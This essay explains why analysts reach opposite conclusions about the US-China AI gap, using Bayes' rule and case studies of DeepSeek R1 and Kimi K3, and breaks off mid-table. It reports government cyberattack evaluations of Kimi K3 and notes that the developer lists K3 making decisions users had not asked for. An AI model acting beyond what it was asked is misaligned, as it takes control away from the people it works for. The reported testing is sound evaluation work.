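# Why analysts of the US-China AI competition reach opposite conclusions from the same evidence

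## What the disagreement is about, and the ideas needed to follow it

The United States and China lead the world in developing artificial intelligence (AI), but analysts disagree about how far apart they are, even when assessing the same models. On 9 October 2026, Cheng Yu reported in China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) that the gap between the best Chinese and American models had shrunk to about 3 percent, the lowest on record. Seven weeks later, Ahmed (2026) warned in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, on the technology site Tom's Hardware, that Chinese models could fall up to nine months behind their competitors. Ahmed attributed this risk to export controls, China's still-maturing chip industry, and a crackdown on distillation, the practice of training one model on another's answers.

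Both figures can be right, because the 3 percent compares performance at one moment and the nine months is a forecast. But a reader would naturally conclude from the first that the American lead is almost gone and from the second that it is safe for now. The same two conclusions return whenever a strong Chinese model appears.

### Companies, chips and copying

In this debate, the frontier means the most capable AI models at a given time, and the public frontier means only those that developers have released. The best-known American developers are OpenAI, which makes the GPT models behind ChatGPT, Anthropic, which makes Claude, and Google, which makes Gemini. ABC News' *As the world debates the risks of AI* (2026) repeatedly mentions four Chinese developers. DeepSeek, a startup, unsettled stock markets worldwide in January 2025 with R1, a cheap and capable model. Beijing-based Moonshot AI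 makes the Kimi models, Z.ai (formerly Zhipu) makes the GLM series, and the technology giant Alibaba makes Qwen.

Export controls are American rules, in force since 2022, that limit the sale to China of advanced AI chips and the machines that make them. Most of the chips come from the American company Nvidia. The chips matter because the supply of computing power, or compute, limits how large a model a developer can train and how many experiments it can run. The rules have had gaps, and Washington has closed some of them late. Gregory Allen testified to the House of Representatives' science committee that, after the first package, Nvidia slowed the connections between its A100 chips without reducing their processing power and sold the result legally in China as the A800. The government did not block the A800 and the similar H800 until October 2023. A newer rule took effect on 19 November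 2026. According to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), it imposes licensing requirements meant to restrict Chinese companies' use of advanced American chips in data centres abroad, where they had been able to use Nvidia processors without importing them.

An open-weight model is one that anyone can download and run, because its developer has published its parameters, the numbers it learns in training. The leading American developers mostly keep their parameters private and sell access to their models. *Two Loops* (Luong 2026), a paper for the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, found that most Chinese laboratories publish theirs and charge far less for their best products. By March 2026 developers had built more than 100,000 variants of Alibaba's Qwen models on Hugging Face, a site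 for sharing models. Open release also affects the argument over who is ahead, because outsiders can run a Chinese model on their own machines and test it as they please.

Distillation means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. It is much cheaper than reaching the same ability unaided, and OpenAI and Anthropic have been trying to stop others from doing it to their models. Z.ai missed its November 2026 date for a new flagship, GLM-5.5, partly because those safeguards had become more effective, a person familiar with the matter told The Business Times. Distillation complicates the evidence in both directions. It lets Chinese developers build on the abilities of American models without needing as many chips as American developers use. Reuters' *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals* (2026) noted that this could undercut the export controls. But a developer who depends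 on distillation needs someone else to build a stronger model first.

### The lead reading and the catch-up reading

The lead reading of a piece of evidence is that the United States is ahead and likely to stay ahead. The catch-up reading of the same evidence is that China has erased, or is about to erase, the American lead.

David Feith argued for the first in terms of compute in an analysis on the Hudson Institute's website. He called compute the factor likely to decide the contest, estimated that Nvidia's leading AI chips were five to eight times as powerful as the best from China's Huawei, and thought the ratio might reach seventeen by 2027. Someone who holds this view can admire a Chinese model and still regard it as a good result from the side in the weaker position. Pukar Hamal, who runs SecurityPal AI, made the same point more bluntly in Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S.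 safety debate* (2026), saying that American companies have the most chips and the most data.

The plainest statement of the catch-up reading was an Axios headline, *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026), published the day after Moonshot released its Kimi K3 model in July. People who hold this view usually point to the trend. The 3 percent in October was down from about 9 percent in May, according to the research firm Bloomberg Intelligence, whose analyst Robert Lea said the speed of the change called into question how long the United States could stay ahead. Zhang Yaqin, a dean at Tsinghua University in Beijing, described a steeper trend to China Daily, saying China was two to three years behind before DeepSeek's breakthrough and has been two to three months behind since.

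Many analysts accept parts of both readings. JPMorganChase's *Beyond the Benchmarks* (2026) scored the two countries on seven dimensions, from hardware to energy. It concluded that the United States keeps a meaningful overall lead, but that the lead is narrower and more fragile than most people suppose and that China is gaining in the areas where gains are hardest to reverse. In testimony to Congress in April 2026, Kyle Chan put the best Chinese models several months or more behind the American frontier, but he also described a Chinese programme, running from chips to applications, that aims to spread AI through industry and government.

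The readings do not follow nationality either. Tang Jie, the founder of Z.ai, told a meeting in Beijing that the performance gap "may be widening", Egypt Independent reported. The China Daily article that announced the 3 percent figure also quoted Yu Xiaohui, a former head of a Chinese state research academy, on China's weaknesses in demanding reasoning and original innovation. On the American side, Alex Stamos, once Facebook's head of security, told Axios it was "arrogant and foolish" to assume that Americans have the best models.

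### Priors, likelihood ratios and posteriors

Probability theory has a precise account of how a person should change their mind, and it allows careful people to disagree after seeing the same thing. A prior is how probable a person thinks a hypothesis is before seeing a piece of evidence. The posterior is how probable they think it afterwards. What carries them from one to the other is the likelihood ratio: how much more probable the evidence is if the hypothesis is true than if it is false. The rule is easiest to use in odds, meaning the probability for a hypothesis divided by the probability against it:

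posterior odds = likelihood ratio × prior odds

This is the odds form of Bayes' rule. Yudkowsky (2016) explained it with a medical test in *Introduction to Bayes' rule*. One patient in five is sick, so the prior odds of sickness are 1 to 4. The test comes back positive for 90 percent of the sick and 30 percent of the healthy, a likelihood ratio of 3. A positive result therefore moves the odds to 3 to 4, a probability of about 43 percent, so the patient is still more likely to be healthy even though the result is evidence of sickness.

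Suppose two analysts are judging the hypothesis that China has erased the American lead or is about to. The first gives it a prior of 0.8 and the second a prior of 0.2. A new Chinese model then places near the top of a ranking. Both analysts think this result is twice as likely if the hypothesis is true as if it is false, say 60 percent versus 30 percent, so both apply a likelihood ratio of 2.

| | Prior | Prior odds | Odds after the release | Posterior |
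|---|---|---|---|---|
| First analyst | 0.8 | 4 to 1 | 8 to 1 | 0.89 |
| Second analyst | 0.2 | 1 to 4 | 1 to 2 | 0.33 |

Both analysts raised their odds on the hypothesis by the same factor. The first now thinks it very probably true and writes that the release is further proof that the lead has gone. The second still puts the odds at 2 to 1 against it and writes that the lead holds. Someone who read only the two articles might conclude that the second analyst had ignored the release, but that analyst's probability rose more, by 13 percentage points compared with 9.

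Arbital's *Bayes' rule*, a page on a site of mathematical explanations, shows how to write the same update as addition. On a logarithmic scale, multiplying the odds by the likelihood ratio becomes adding a fixed amount. Everyone who accepts the ratio adds the same amount, so the distance between two such people on that scale never changes. Here the first analyst's odds were sixteen times the second's both before and after the release.

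The two analysts can still reach the same verdict if the evidence keeps pointing one way. After three releases with a ratio of 2 each, the first analyst is at 0.97 and the second at 0.67, so both now call the hypothesis probable. This requires three separate pieces of evidence, and three rankings of one model don't count as three. But if an American company answers each Chinese release with a model that counts equally strongly the other way, a ratio of one half, the analysts return to 0.8 and 0.2 every time. They could then go on disagreeing for years despite plenty of news.

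Much therefore depends on the likelihood ratio, and people often get it wrong by asking only whether the evidence fits their hypothesis. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inductive Logic*, evidence supports a hypothesis by undermining its competitors. An excellent Chinese model fits the catch-up reading, but it supports that reading only to the extent that it would be surprising under the lead reading, and a country six months behind a fast-moving frontier will also produce excellent models. A result that both hypotheses predict equally well has a ratio of 1 and should not change anyone's view.

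### Disagreements that look alike

The two analysts in the table show lasting disagreement. They saw the same evidence, agreed on what it meant and changed their views in the same direction, but they ended on opposite sides of the question because they started there. In belief divergence, by contrast, two people move further apart after seeing the same evidence.

Suppose the second analyst suspects that the new model owes its score to distillation, and so sees the score as a sign of dependence on American models. The analyst judges that the score would be half as likely if China were closing the gap as if it were not. The ratio is now one half, so the odds fall from 1 to 4 to 1 to 8, and the posterior is 0.11. The first analyst, who doesn't suspect this, still goes up to 0.89. After one release, the difference between their estimates has grown from 60 to 78 percentage points.

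Different priors could never have sent them in opposite directions. For that they must disagree about the likelihood ratio, and the ratio rests on background assumptions, beliefs about something other than the hypothesis that affect what the evidence means. The technical definition already makes room for these: in Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes’ Theorem* a likelihood expresses how well a hypothesis predicts the data given the background information. (In plain percentages two people who share a ratio can also drift apart a little, if both start near zero. On the logarithmic scale they cannot.)

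Two people may also seem to disagree when they are answering different questions. In a December post on the forum LessWrong, *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) proposed asking instead how large the gap would be if American companies slowed down. The answer could be worrying even if the present lead is comfortable, because part of China's ability comes from American models and chips and part is homegrown. The research firm Rhodium Group's *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* described China as competing "on a different axis", the deployment of cheap, near-frontier models. One analyst may ask which country will have the best model and answer "the United States", while another asks whose models the world's factories will run and answers "China". They could agree about every fact, so new evidence would not settle their disagreement, though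 stating the two questions clearly might resolve it.

### How far the evidence is really the same

Analysts often share only part of their evidence, because the public record on Chinese AI is large and they pick different items from it. A writer who already holds a view can find a credible estimate to support it. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation put DeepSeek's V4 Pro about eight months behind the leading American models, according to The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race*. Britain's AI Security Institute put leading Chinese open-weight models, including V4 Pro, four to seven months behind, compared with six to ten for most of 2025, as NDTV reported. Tom's Hardware, which carried Ahmed's nine-month warning, also published *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*, which drew on a report from Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser.

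Analysts on both sides can cite the same table of results. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the blogger scaling01 (2026) tallied the 35 benchmark results that Moonshot published for its model Kimi K3. Kimi K3 beat Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 of them and Anthropic's stronger model, Claude Fable 5, on 12.

This kind of selection can make two analysts disagree even if they differ in no other way. Suppose both start with a prior of 0.5, and the record contains one item with a likelihood ratio of 2 and another with a ratio of one half. An analyst who reads only the first item ends at 0.67, one who reads only the second ends at 0.33, and one who reads both stays at 0.5.

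In some cases, though, both sides are interpreting the same evidence. DeepSeek trained R1 on H800s, reduced-capability Nvidia chips that were initially legal to export to China. *The 'AI Arms Race' is Unhinged* (Liu and Widder, 2026) compares how official texts on each side described those chips. American texts treated them as a chokepoint with leaks, and so as a reason to tighten export controls. China's state news agency, Xinhua, treated them as proof that the controls had failed and had pushed Chinese firms to innovate.

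Analysts might split this way for three reasons. They may be measuring different things, in which case "3 percent" and "nine months" don't conflict. They may reason soundly to opposite conclusions because they start from different assumptions about distillation or how much chips matter. Or they may be engaged in motivated reasoning, which means weighing evidence to favor the conclusion they want without noticing it. An official who wants stricter controls, or a company that wants looser ones, has an interest in how people judge the next Chinese model.

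The explanations can all be true at once, even of one person, but they have different implications. If analysts disagree because they use different measures, the dispute should shrink once both sides say what they are measuring. If they start from different assumptions, each side should be able to agree that the other's conclusion would follow if its premises were right. If their reasoning is motivated, they should demand stronger evidence for results they dislike than for results they like.

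## Two Chinese releases and the opposite readings of each

DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025, and Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026. Share prices fell after both releases, and within days people on each side of the argument were citing the model as proof that they had been right. R1 mainly started an argument about how much computing a strong model needs, while K3 started one about how good the best Chinese models have become.

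### DeepSeek R1

R1 is a reasoning model, which works through a problem in writing before it answers. OpenAI had shown the first prominent model of this kind, o1, in September 2024, and many observers thought its method was years ahead of anything abroad. Four months later, R1 matched or nearly matched o1 on tests of graduate-level science, competition mathematics and programming, as Dean Ball (2025) noted in *What DeepSeek r1 Means*. DeepSeek published the weights and a detailed paper, and it let users read R1's reasoning, while OpenAI kept o1's hidden. By 26 January DeepSeek's app topped Apple's download chart, and the next day Nvidia's shares fell 17 percent.

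DeepSeek built R1 from V3, a general language model it had released a month earlier, by adding reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many problems and training strengthens whatever led to correct answers. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes a first attempt, R1-Zero, that reasoned well but mixed languages and was hard to read. The company then collected thousands of examples of readable reasoning, ran reinforcement learning again, trained the model further on selected outputs, and finished with a round meant to make it more helpful and less harmful.

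The reported training cost of about $5.5 million alarmed investors. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1*, a paper from Italy's central bank by Marco Taboga (2026), gives the exact figure as $5.576 million. This is the computing cost of training V3. It leaves out earlier research and the trial runs in which engineers remove parts of a design to see what each contributes. It also leaves out R1's reinforcement learning, which cost about another $294,000 according to a later peer-reviewed account, and, as Ball pointed out, the cost of buying the chips, building a data centre and hiring staff.

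DeepSeek's figure for training costs is still informative. The Stanford AI Index put the cost of computing for training GPT-4 at about $79 million, Meta's Llama 3.1-405B at $170 million and Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra at $192 million. These figures also cover the training of a single model, so they make a fairer comparison than the billions that American companies spend in total. But DeepSeek's figure came mostly from the company itself, and Taboga notes that later analysts doubted it.

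Users could check DeepSeek's price themselves. It charged $2.19 per million output tokens (a token is a word or part of one), while OpenAI charged $60 for o1-preview, about 27 times as much.

John Villasenor set out the catch-up reading on 29 January, in Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (2025). American companies and the designers of Washington's export controls had both assumed that an advanced model requires a massive amount of computing. DeepSeek's engineers couldn't get that much, so they learned to use what they had more efficiently. If their reported costs were right, Villasenor argued, the controls might be speeding up China's progress, because a company with plenty of chips feels little pressure to use them well. He expected that China would also make its own leading-edge chips in time, and would then have both the hardware and the efficient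 methods. He also thought Chinese firms could get around the controls by buying chips on the black market and using computers in other countries. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen called R1 "AI's Sputnik moment", after the satellite with which the Soviet Union surprised the United States in 1957.

In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, accepted the $6 million figure but denied that it was surprising. He estimated that the cost of training a model of a given ability falls by a factor of about four each year as methods and chips improve. Anthropic had trained Claude 3.5 Sonnet nine to twelve months earlier, so an equally good model should by then have cost a quarter to a third as much. Amodei also judged V3 to be less capable than Sonnet, by enough to cut the expected cost by about half again. Together these give a factor of about eight, so a V3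 that cost an eighth as much as Sonnet would be on trend.

He said only that Sonnet cost "a few $10M's". The trend predicted that V3 would cost one-eighth as much as Sonnet. At $5.6 million, V3 was on trend if Sonnet cost about $45 million, but more expensive than the trend predicted if Sonnet cost $30 million. His argument implies a likelihood ratio close to 1 in Bayes' rule, because a cheap, slightly weaker model was due at about that time whether or not China was closing the gap.

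The argument depends heavily on the factor of four, which was Amodei's guess. A 2020 paper from his team had put the yearly gain from better algorithms at 1.68, not counting better hardware, and he thought the rate had since risen. But with 1.68 in place of four, the trend predicts a model only about 3.4 times cheaper, and a V3 that cost an eighth as much as Sonnet would be well ahead of the trend. Amodei did concede that a Chinese company had, for the first time, been the first to show the expected fall in cost, and he called that geopolitically significant.

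Amodei was less impressed by R1. He argued that reinforcement learning for reasoning was so new that spending $1 million on it instead of $100,000 brought huge gains, so for a short time any company with a strong base model could produce a good reasoning model. He expected this to end as companies began spending hundreds of millions on reinforcement learning. He also thought the cost of one training run was a poor guide to DeepSeek's overall spending. He cited press reports, which he couldn't confirm, that the company had 50,000 of Nvidia's Hopper-generation chips, worth about $1 billion. He guessed this was within a factor of two or three of what the big American developers had. On this view, DeepSeek was never very short of chips. Amodei expected the next stage to need millions of chips, and argued that a country could smuggle $1 billion worth but would struggle to hide $100 billion worth.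 He concluded that Washington should tighten export controls.

Miles Brundage, who had recently left OpenAI after six years on its policy and preparedness teams, reached the same conclusion on the ChinaTalk podcast by a different route. He agreed with Villasenor that the shortage of chips had forced DeepSeek to be efficient, but rejected the inference that the shortage had helped. If fewer chips were better, he asked, why not take them away from American companies too? DeepSeek's chief executive had said that the problem was never money but the ban on advanced chips. Brundage compared the first reasoning models to GPT-2, OpenAI's primitive 2019 model, and said that people were mistaking an early step in a new method for the end of it. A company with more chips could train the next version sooner and, once it had a good model, run more copies of it. He granted that the controls were imperfect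 but thought critics were wrong to conclude from this that they were counterproductive.

Commentators usually cite Amodei and Brundage together, but the two disagreed about an important fact. Amodei said that the controls were not the main reason for DeepSeek's innovations, and Brundage said that they had made its efficiency more likely. Brundage's position addresses Villasenor's argument more directly because it accepts that the controls encouraged efficiency. Villasenor's strongest reply is that, although nobody prefers fewer chips today, an industry that learns efficiency under pressure may be better placed in ten years, when it makes its own chips. Amodei would answer that efficient methods don't stay secret. DeepSeek published its methods, and he expected American companies to use them to train better models on their larger fleets of chips.

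Ball, then a research fellow at George Mason University, took a position between the two. He answered "a decisive no" to the question of whether R1 had shown that the controls had failed or that the American lead was gone. But he also thought the controls could never have stopped one Chinese company from matching one American model, because the reasoning method was an algorithm that a good researcher anywhere could discover. DeepSeek had also bought Nvidia's A800 and H800 chips through the gap in the first rules, so the controls had not yet had their full effect. He saw their purpose as denying China the computing power to serve AI to millions of people, which is where he thought the economic and military benefits lie. He saw the American weakness in open-weight models, where Meta was the only American company publishing anything near the frontier. *DeepSeek's Lesson* (2025), a commentary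 for the research organisation RAND, likewise treated the $5.6 million as a challenge to old assumptions and asked for smarter controls.

A few weeks later, The Diplomat's *DeepSeek Reflects Both the Success and Failure of US Tech Containment* argued that both readings could be true. The controls had slowed Chinese companies, as Amodei and Brundage held, but had also pushed them towards cheap models that run on modest hardware and spread easily. Within two months Chinese firms had built DeepSeek's models into internet services, electric cars and schools. If the country that uses AI most widely wins the competition, the controls could fail even if they work as designed.

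Later events have counted against one part of the catch-up reading, the idea that the world would now need fewer chips. Nvidia's quarterly revenue rose from $44 billion in the quarter to April 2025 to $82 billion a year later. Taboga explains this by the Jevons paradox, the tendency of people to use more of a resource in total when they learn to use it efficiently. Traffic on OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes requests to many companies' models, grew from 0.53 trillion tokens a week when R1 came out to 58 trillion in July 2026. Over that period, the number of tokens handled by the four leading American developers' closed models grew nearly fortyfold, but their share of traffic fell from 64 to 23 percent. Analysts who favor the lead reading can cite the growth in tokens, while those who favor the catch-up reading can cite the fall in share.

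None of these writers disputed R1's test scores, price or open weights, or that DeepSeek had good engineers and fewer advanced chips than its American rivals. They disagreed about what a cheap training run implied about how much computing power a Chinese company needs to stay near the frontier. Villasenor treated the run as an example of what advanced AI would cost from then on. Amodei thought the run depended on a large stock of chips, and he and Brundage both thought the method was at its earliest and cheapest stage. Most of what each of them said about export controls follows from how they interpreted the run.

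### Kimi K3

Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, about four times as many as R1. For each token it activates only 16 of its 896 "experts", blocks of parameters that specialise during training. Moonshot promised the weights by 27 July and published them with a technical report (The Decoder, *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure*, 2026).

The first results came from Arena, which shows people two anonymous models' responses to the same request and ranks the models by which responses people prefer. Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026) reports that K3 came first in front-end coding, which means building the visible part of websites, ahead of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the broader text ranking, it tied with Sol and beat the standard version of Claude Opus 4.8. Neurohive's *Kimi K3 Review*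 gives the front-end coding scores as 1,678 for K3 and 1,634 for Fable 5. On the Elo scale, that 44-point gap is a real but narrow lead, meaning that people preferred K3's page in about 56 percent of direct comparisons.

Moonshot AI made more modest claims about K3 than many of its admirers did. In its announcement, *Kimi K3* (2026), the company wrote that K3's overall performance "still trails the most powerful proprietary models", naming Fable 5 and Sol. Its own table shows K3 ahead of both on a test of very long programming tasks, with 42 points to Fable 5's 35 and Sol's 39. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, K3 scored 43.5 and Fable 5 scored 53.3. The company also listed limitations, including "a noticeable gap in user experience" and a habit of making decisions the user had not asked for. The evaluation company Artificial Analysis ranked K3 third on its general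 index, level with Opus 4.8.

K3 was also not cheap in the way that R1 had been. Taboga compared its price and speed with those of its rivals, along with the total cost of running each model through the whole Artificial Analysis test suite:

| Model | Price per million output tokens | Cost of the test suite | Tokens per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | $50.00 | $5,631 | 73 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | $30.00 | $3,443 | 69 |
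| Claude Opus 4.8 | $25.00 | $3,753 | 58 |
| Kimi K3 | $15.00 | $2,437 | 33 |
| GLM-5.2 (Z.ai) | $4.40 | $712 | 177 |

K3 cost half as much per token as Sol but used about twice as many tokens as the typical model, so running the whole suite cost only 29 percent less than with Sol. K3 was also the slowest of the five models.

Investors seem to have treated the two releases differently. The S&P 500 lost 1.5 percent around each one, but in January 2025 the losses fell hardest on chip companies. In July 2026 Nvidia lost 4.6 percent, while the Chinese developers Z.ai and MiniMax lost 35 and 17 percent. Taboga suggests that investors took R1 as news about how much computing AI needs, and K3 as news that one more company could sell a near-frontier model, which hurts companies that sell little besides models. He warns against drawing strong conclusions from these price changes, since earnings reports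 and a renewed war between the United States and Iran moved prices on the same days.

K3 cast doubt on at least one forecast. A week before its release, the research firm SemiAnalysis wrote that Chinese laboratories were "simply too compute poor to truly reach the frontier". Anika Somaia of Google DeepMind drew attention to that sentence. The Decoder's *Just like Deepseek, China's Kimi K3 is forcing Western AI labs* reported her view that the export controls and the hundreds of billions that American companies are spending on data centres both rest on the assumption that computing power determines ability. She argued that Moonshot, with about 300 employees, had shown that a small team with good judgement could reduce the computing it needed. Dylan Patel, who founded SemiAnalysis, agreed that talent and research had made up for much of the shortage. He added that Chinese companies can easily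 rent chips abroad. If Moonshot did so, it may have had more computing power than his firm had assumed.

Read literally, the forecast held up, since Moonshot itself said K3 had not reached the frontier. A Fortune article, *Moonshot’s Kimi K3 pushes Chinese AI into Fable-level territory* (Gordon, 2026), reported expectations that held up less well. Analysts had not expected a Chinese model as powerful as Fable 5 until early 2027. Such forecasts are useful here because people made them before seeing the evidence, and they show how much a strong model would surprise someone who held the lead reading. But K3 refutes the early-2027 forecast only if "as powerful as Fable" can include a slightly weaker model.

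Some analysts immediately took K3 as evidence that China was catching up. Axios declared the American lead erased, reasoning that K3 had caught up with models that had defined the American frontier only weeks earlier. American officials had taken comfort in estimates of a six- to twelve-month gap, such as their own testers' April estimate for DeepSeek V4 Pro. K3 could also change the market without being the best model, since many customers would prefer one that was nearly as good, cost 40 percent less than Opus 4.8 and ran on their own machines. The Korea Times' *Another 'DeepSeek moment'?* reported that Morgan Stanley saw an "all-round catch-up" in scale, performance and pricing. Analysts told the South China Morning Post that the gap could shrink to weeks (Xinmei Shen, 2026, *Why China’s open-weight AI model Kimi K3 is sparking anxiety*). Others used K3 to support their views about American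 policy. In Constantin (2026), *Trump's AI advisor says Kimi K3 shows*, the investor Vinod Khosla blamed American immigration policy and the AI critic Gary Marcus questioned a trillion dollars of American spending.

The lag of "weeks" depends on the starting date. Axios counted from June, when Fable 5 replaced Opus 4.8 as Anthropic's best model, rather than from Opus 4.8's earlier release. Ball, who by then worked for OpenAI, told his followers that K3 was very good and that in long coding sessions it matched the best public models of the first quarter of 2026, which implies a lag of three and a half to six and a half months.

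Six days after the Axios article, two government bodies, Britain's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, published the evidence that the lead reading has relied on most. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports the results of tests of K3's ability to attack computers. In the first, ExploitBench, a model receives 41 known flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser and tries to turn each into a working attack. The worst outcome for a victim is arbitrary code execution, which lets the attacker take control of the target. K3 never achieved it, while the strongest American models achieved it on 20 of the 41 tasks on average. Counting partial progress, K3 scored 32 percent and the top American models averaged 76 percent, according to Shen (2026), in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack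 ability, study shows*.

The other test was a simulated attack on a company network of about twenty machines, in 32 steps that would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. K3 reached step 17 on average, against 28.5 for the strongest American models. It completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, while the two best publicly released closed models completed it in six and seven. With only ten attempts, K3's true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from under 1 percent to about 45 percent. The result on arbitrary code execution, where K3 failed all 41 tasks, is more certain. If K3 could complete even 7 percent of such tasks, it would have had only about a one in twenty chance of failing them all.

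UK AISI and CAISI called their findings preliminary, and the way Moonshot hosted K3 limited them to a few tests. They tested the American models with safeguards off, although the public gets those models with safeguards on. K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks, so an ordinary user might get more help with an attack from K3 than from a stronger American model that refuses. K3 also beat GLM-5.2, which reached step 11 and was previously the best open-weight model at such work.

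American officials used the assessment to make a broader claim. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick cited it, and David Sacks, President Trump's AI adviser, took it as confirmation that American models were still ahead and wrote that the panic over Kimi had to stop, as InternetUA's *Паніка через Kimi має припинитися* (2026) reported. The two institutes had tested only hacking. Their results are good evidence of an American lead in a skill that matters to governments, but they can't show who leads in writing software or analysing documents, where K3's scores were much closer to those of American models.

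The American lead in hacking has since stayed about the same length while Chinese models have improved. On 8 December 2026 UK AISI reported in *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) that Moonshot's October model matched Anthropic's June model, Mythos 5, on three new simulated networks, a lag of about four months. Its researchers judged that the gap had broadly held since their July estimate. This fits the lead reading, since Mythos 5 is no longer Anthropic's strongest model. It also fits a modest form of the catch-up reading, since by November anyone could download a model with abilities that had seemed out of reach for K3 in July.

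Both sides agree that K3 was the strongest open-weight model of its day and came close to the best American models on public tests, though it trailed two of them overall. They also agree that it cost less than the American models, though by a smaller margin than DeepSeek's models did, and was much worse at hacking. They disagree about which of these results measures the US lead. Axios chose general ability and price, while Lutnick and Sacks chose hacking.

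### The steps at which the readings part

In both cases, analysts disagreed about the same few inferences. The order of these inferences varies, and an analyst may make one that favors China catching up and then another that favors the US keeping its lead.

1. Which measure counts. Most published comparisons of R1 used tests with right and wrong answers, such as examinations in mathematics and science. Amodei gave more weight to practical programming, where he thought Claude 3.5 Sonnet remained much better than V3. With K3 the choice was between Arena's votes, general indexes and hacking tests.

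2. Whether the developer copied the capability. V3 often claimed to be an OpenAI model, and Ball thought it very likely that DeepSeek had trained it on OpenAI's outputs. In November 2026 the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) published a joint report by House chairmen who concluded that much of China's apparent progress rests on capabilities extracted from American models. Michiel Bakker, a researcher at MIT and Google DeepMind, thought that K3's results were impossible to explain by distillation alone, The Decoder reported.

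3. How many chips the developer used. A strong model from a company with few chips is evidence that chips matter less than people thought, and the same model from a company with a large hidden supply is not. The 50,000 chips in the DeepSeek reports were never certain. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, claimed that Moonshot had broken export controls by developing K3 on Nvidia chips, and in late July ChinaTechNews' *Panic over Moonshot’s Kimi K3 is a sputnik moment for ‘open’ AI* (2026) noted that neither company had publicly addressed the claim.

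4. What remains unreleased. When R1 matched o1, OpenAI had already announced a stronger successor, o3. When K3 approached Fable 5, Anthropic was restricting Mythos 5, the model on which it had based Fable, to a small group of companies, as Gordon explained, and new models from both American companies were on the way. People who hold the lead reading count these models as part of the American lead. Axios expected them too, but argued that even if they restored some distance, China had shown that it could close the gap quickly.

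## What is being measured: percentages, months and different meanings of "ahead"

In the spring of 2026, two American institutions published estimates of the gap within three weeks of each other. Stanford University's AI Index, an annual statistical survey of the field, put the best American model 2.7 percent ahead of the best Chinese one. CAISI (2026), the US government's testing centre, put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the frontier. Analysts who think China is catching up can cite Stanford's figure, while those who think the United States is keeping its lead can cite CAISI's.

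Most of the conflict between these two numbers goes away once each one is clearly defined. Some disagreement remains about which tests deserve the most weight, and stating the units more carefully can't settle it.

### The Arena score

Stanford took its figure from Arena, a site where people choose between two anonymous models' answers. ciw.news' *China closes the AI model gap but trails the U.S* (2026) gives March 2026 scores of 1,503 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and 1,464 for Dola-Seed 2.0 Preview, from TikTok's owner ByteDance. The 39-point difference is 2.7 percent of the lower score.

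Arena scores work like chess ratings. The difference between two scores predicts how often voters will prefer one model to the other:

probability that voters prefer A to B = 1 / (1 + 10^((score of B − score of A) / 400))

With a 39-point lead, Opus 4.6 would win about 56 percent of votes against Dola-Seed. *China has 'nearly erased' America's lead in AI* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports that in May 2023 OpenAI's GPT-4 had more than 1,300 points and the best Chinese model fewer than 1,000. At that gap, voters would have preferred GPT-4 at least 85 percent of the time. These win rates show that Chinese developers made a large gain in those three years.

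The 2.7 percent adds nothing to this, because the zero on Arena's scale is arbitrary, like the zero on the Celsius scale. The formula uses only the difference between scores. If Arena subtracted 1,000 from every model's score, its predictions would stay the same, but the scores would be 503 and 464 and the American lead would become 8.4 percent. If it added 1,000, the lead would be 1.6 percent.

The Stanford figure is also weaker evidence of a recent trend than the headlines suggested. DeepSeek's R1 came within 0.4 percent of the leading American model in February 2025, ciw.news noted, and the gap then moved between near parity and a few percent. By Stanford's measure, the American lead was larger in March 2026 than in February 2025.

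Arena votes record which answer people prefer, which is useful to a company choosing a chat assistant. But most voters ask for things that several models can do well, and they rarely check whether a model could finish a long and difficult job. Two models can therefore receive almost equal scores even if one can do much harder work.

### How CAISI arrived at eight months

CAISI borrowed its method from educational testing. When many students answer many exam questions, item response theory estimates how able each student is and how hard each question is, using only the record of right and wrong answers. CAISI treated AI models as the students and test tasks as the questions. In the simple version it chose, each model has an ability θ, each task has a difficulty δ, and the probability that the model solves the task is

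p = σ(θ − δ), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

A model succeeds half the time when its ability, θ, equals the task's difficulty, δ. Its odds of success, p / (1 − p), are e^(θ − δ). When two models try the same task, the difficulty cancels out, so the ratio of their odds depends only on the difference in their abilities.

CAISI then converted the abilities to a scale on which 200 points mean about three times the odds of solving a task. V4 Pro scored 800, Opus 4.6 scored 999 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. The 460 points between V4 Pro and GPT-5.5 mean that V4 Pro's odds on any given task were 12 to 14 times lower, depending on how the factor of three is rounded. If GPT-5.5 solves a task half the time, V4 Pro's predicted success rate is about 7 percent. That rate rises to about 40 percent on tasks GPT-5.5 solves 90 percent of the time, and to about 88 percent on tasks it solves 99 percent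 of the time, so easy tests make models look close together.

The eight months came from a comparison with older models. V4 performed about as well as GPT-5, which OpenAI had released eight months earlier. The statistical error is small by comparison. CAISI gave each score a margin of 28 points either way, which shifts the lag by less than a month. The choice of tests matters far more, as the results of the evaluation show:

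| Domain | Test | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
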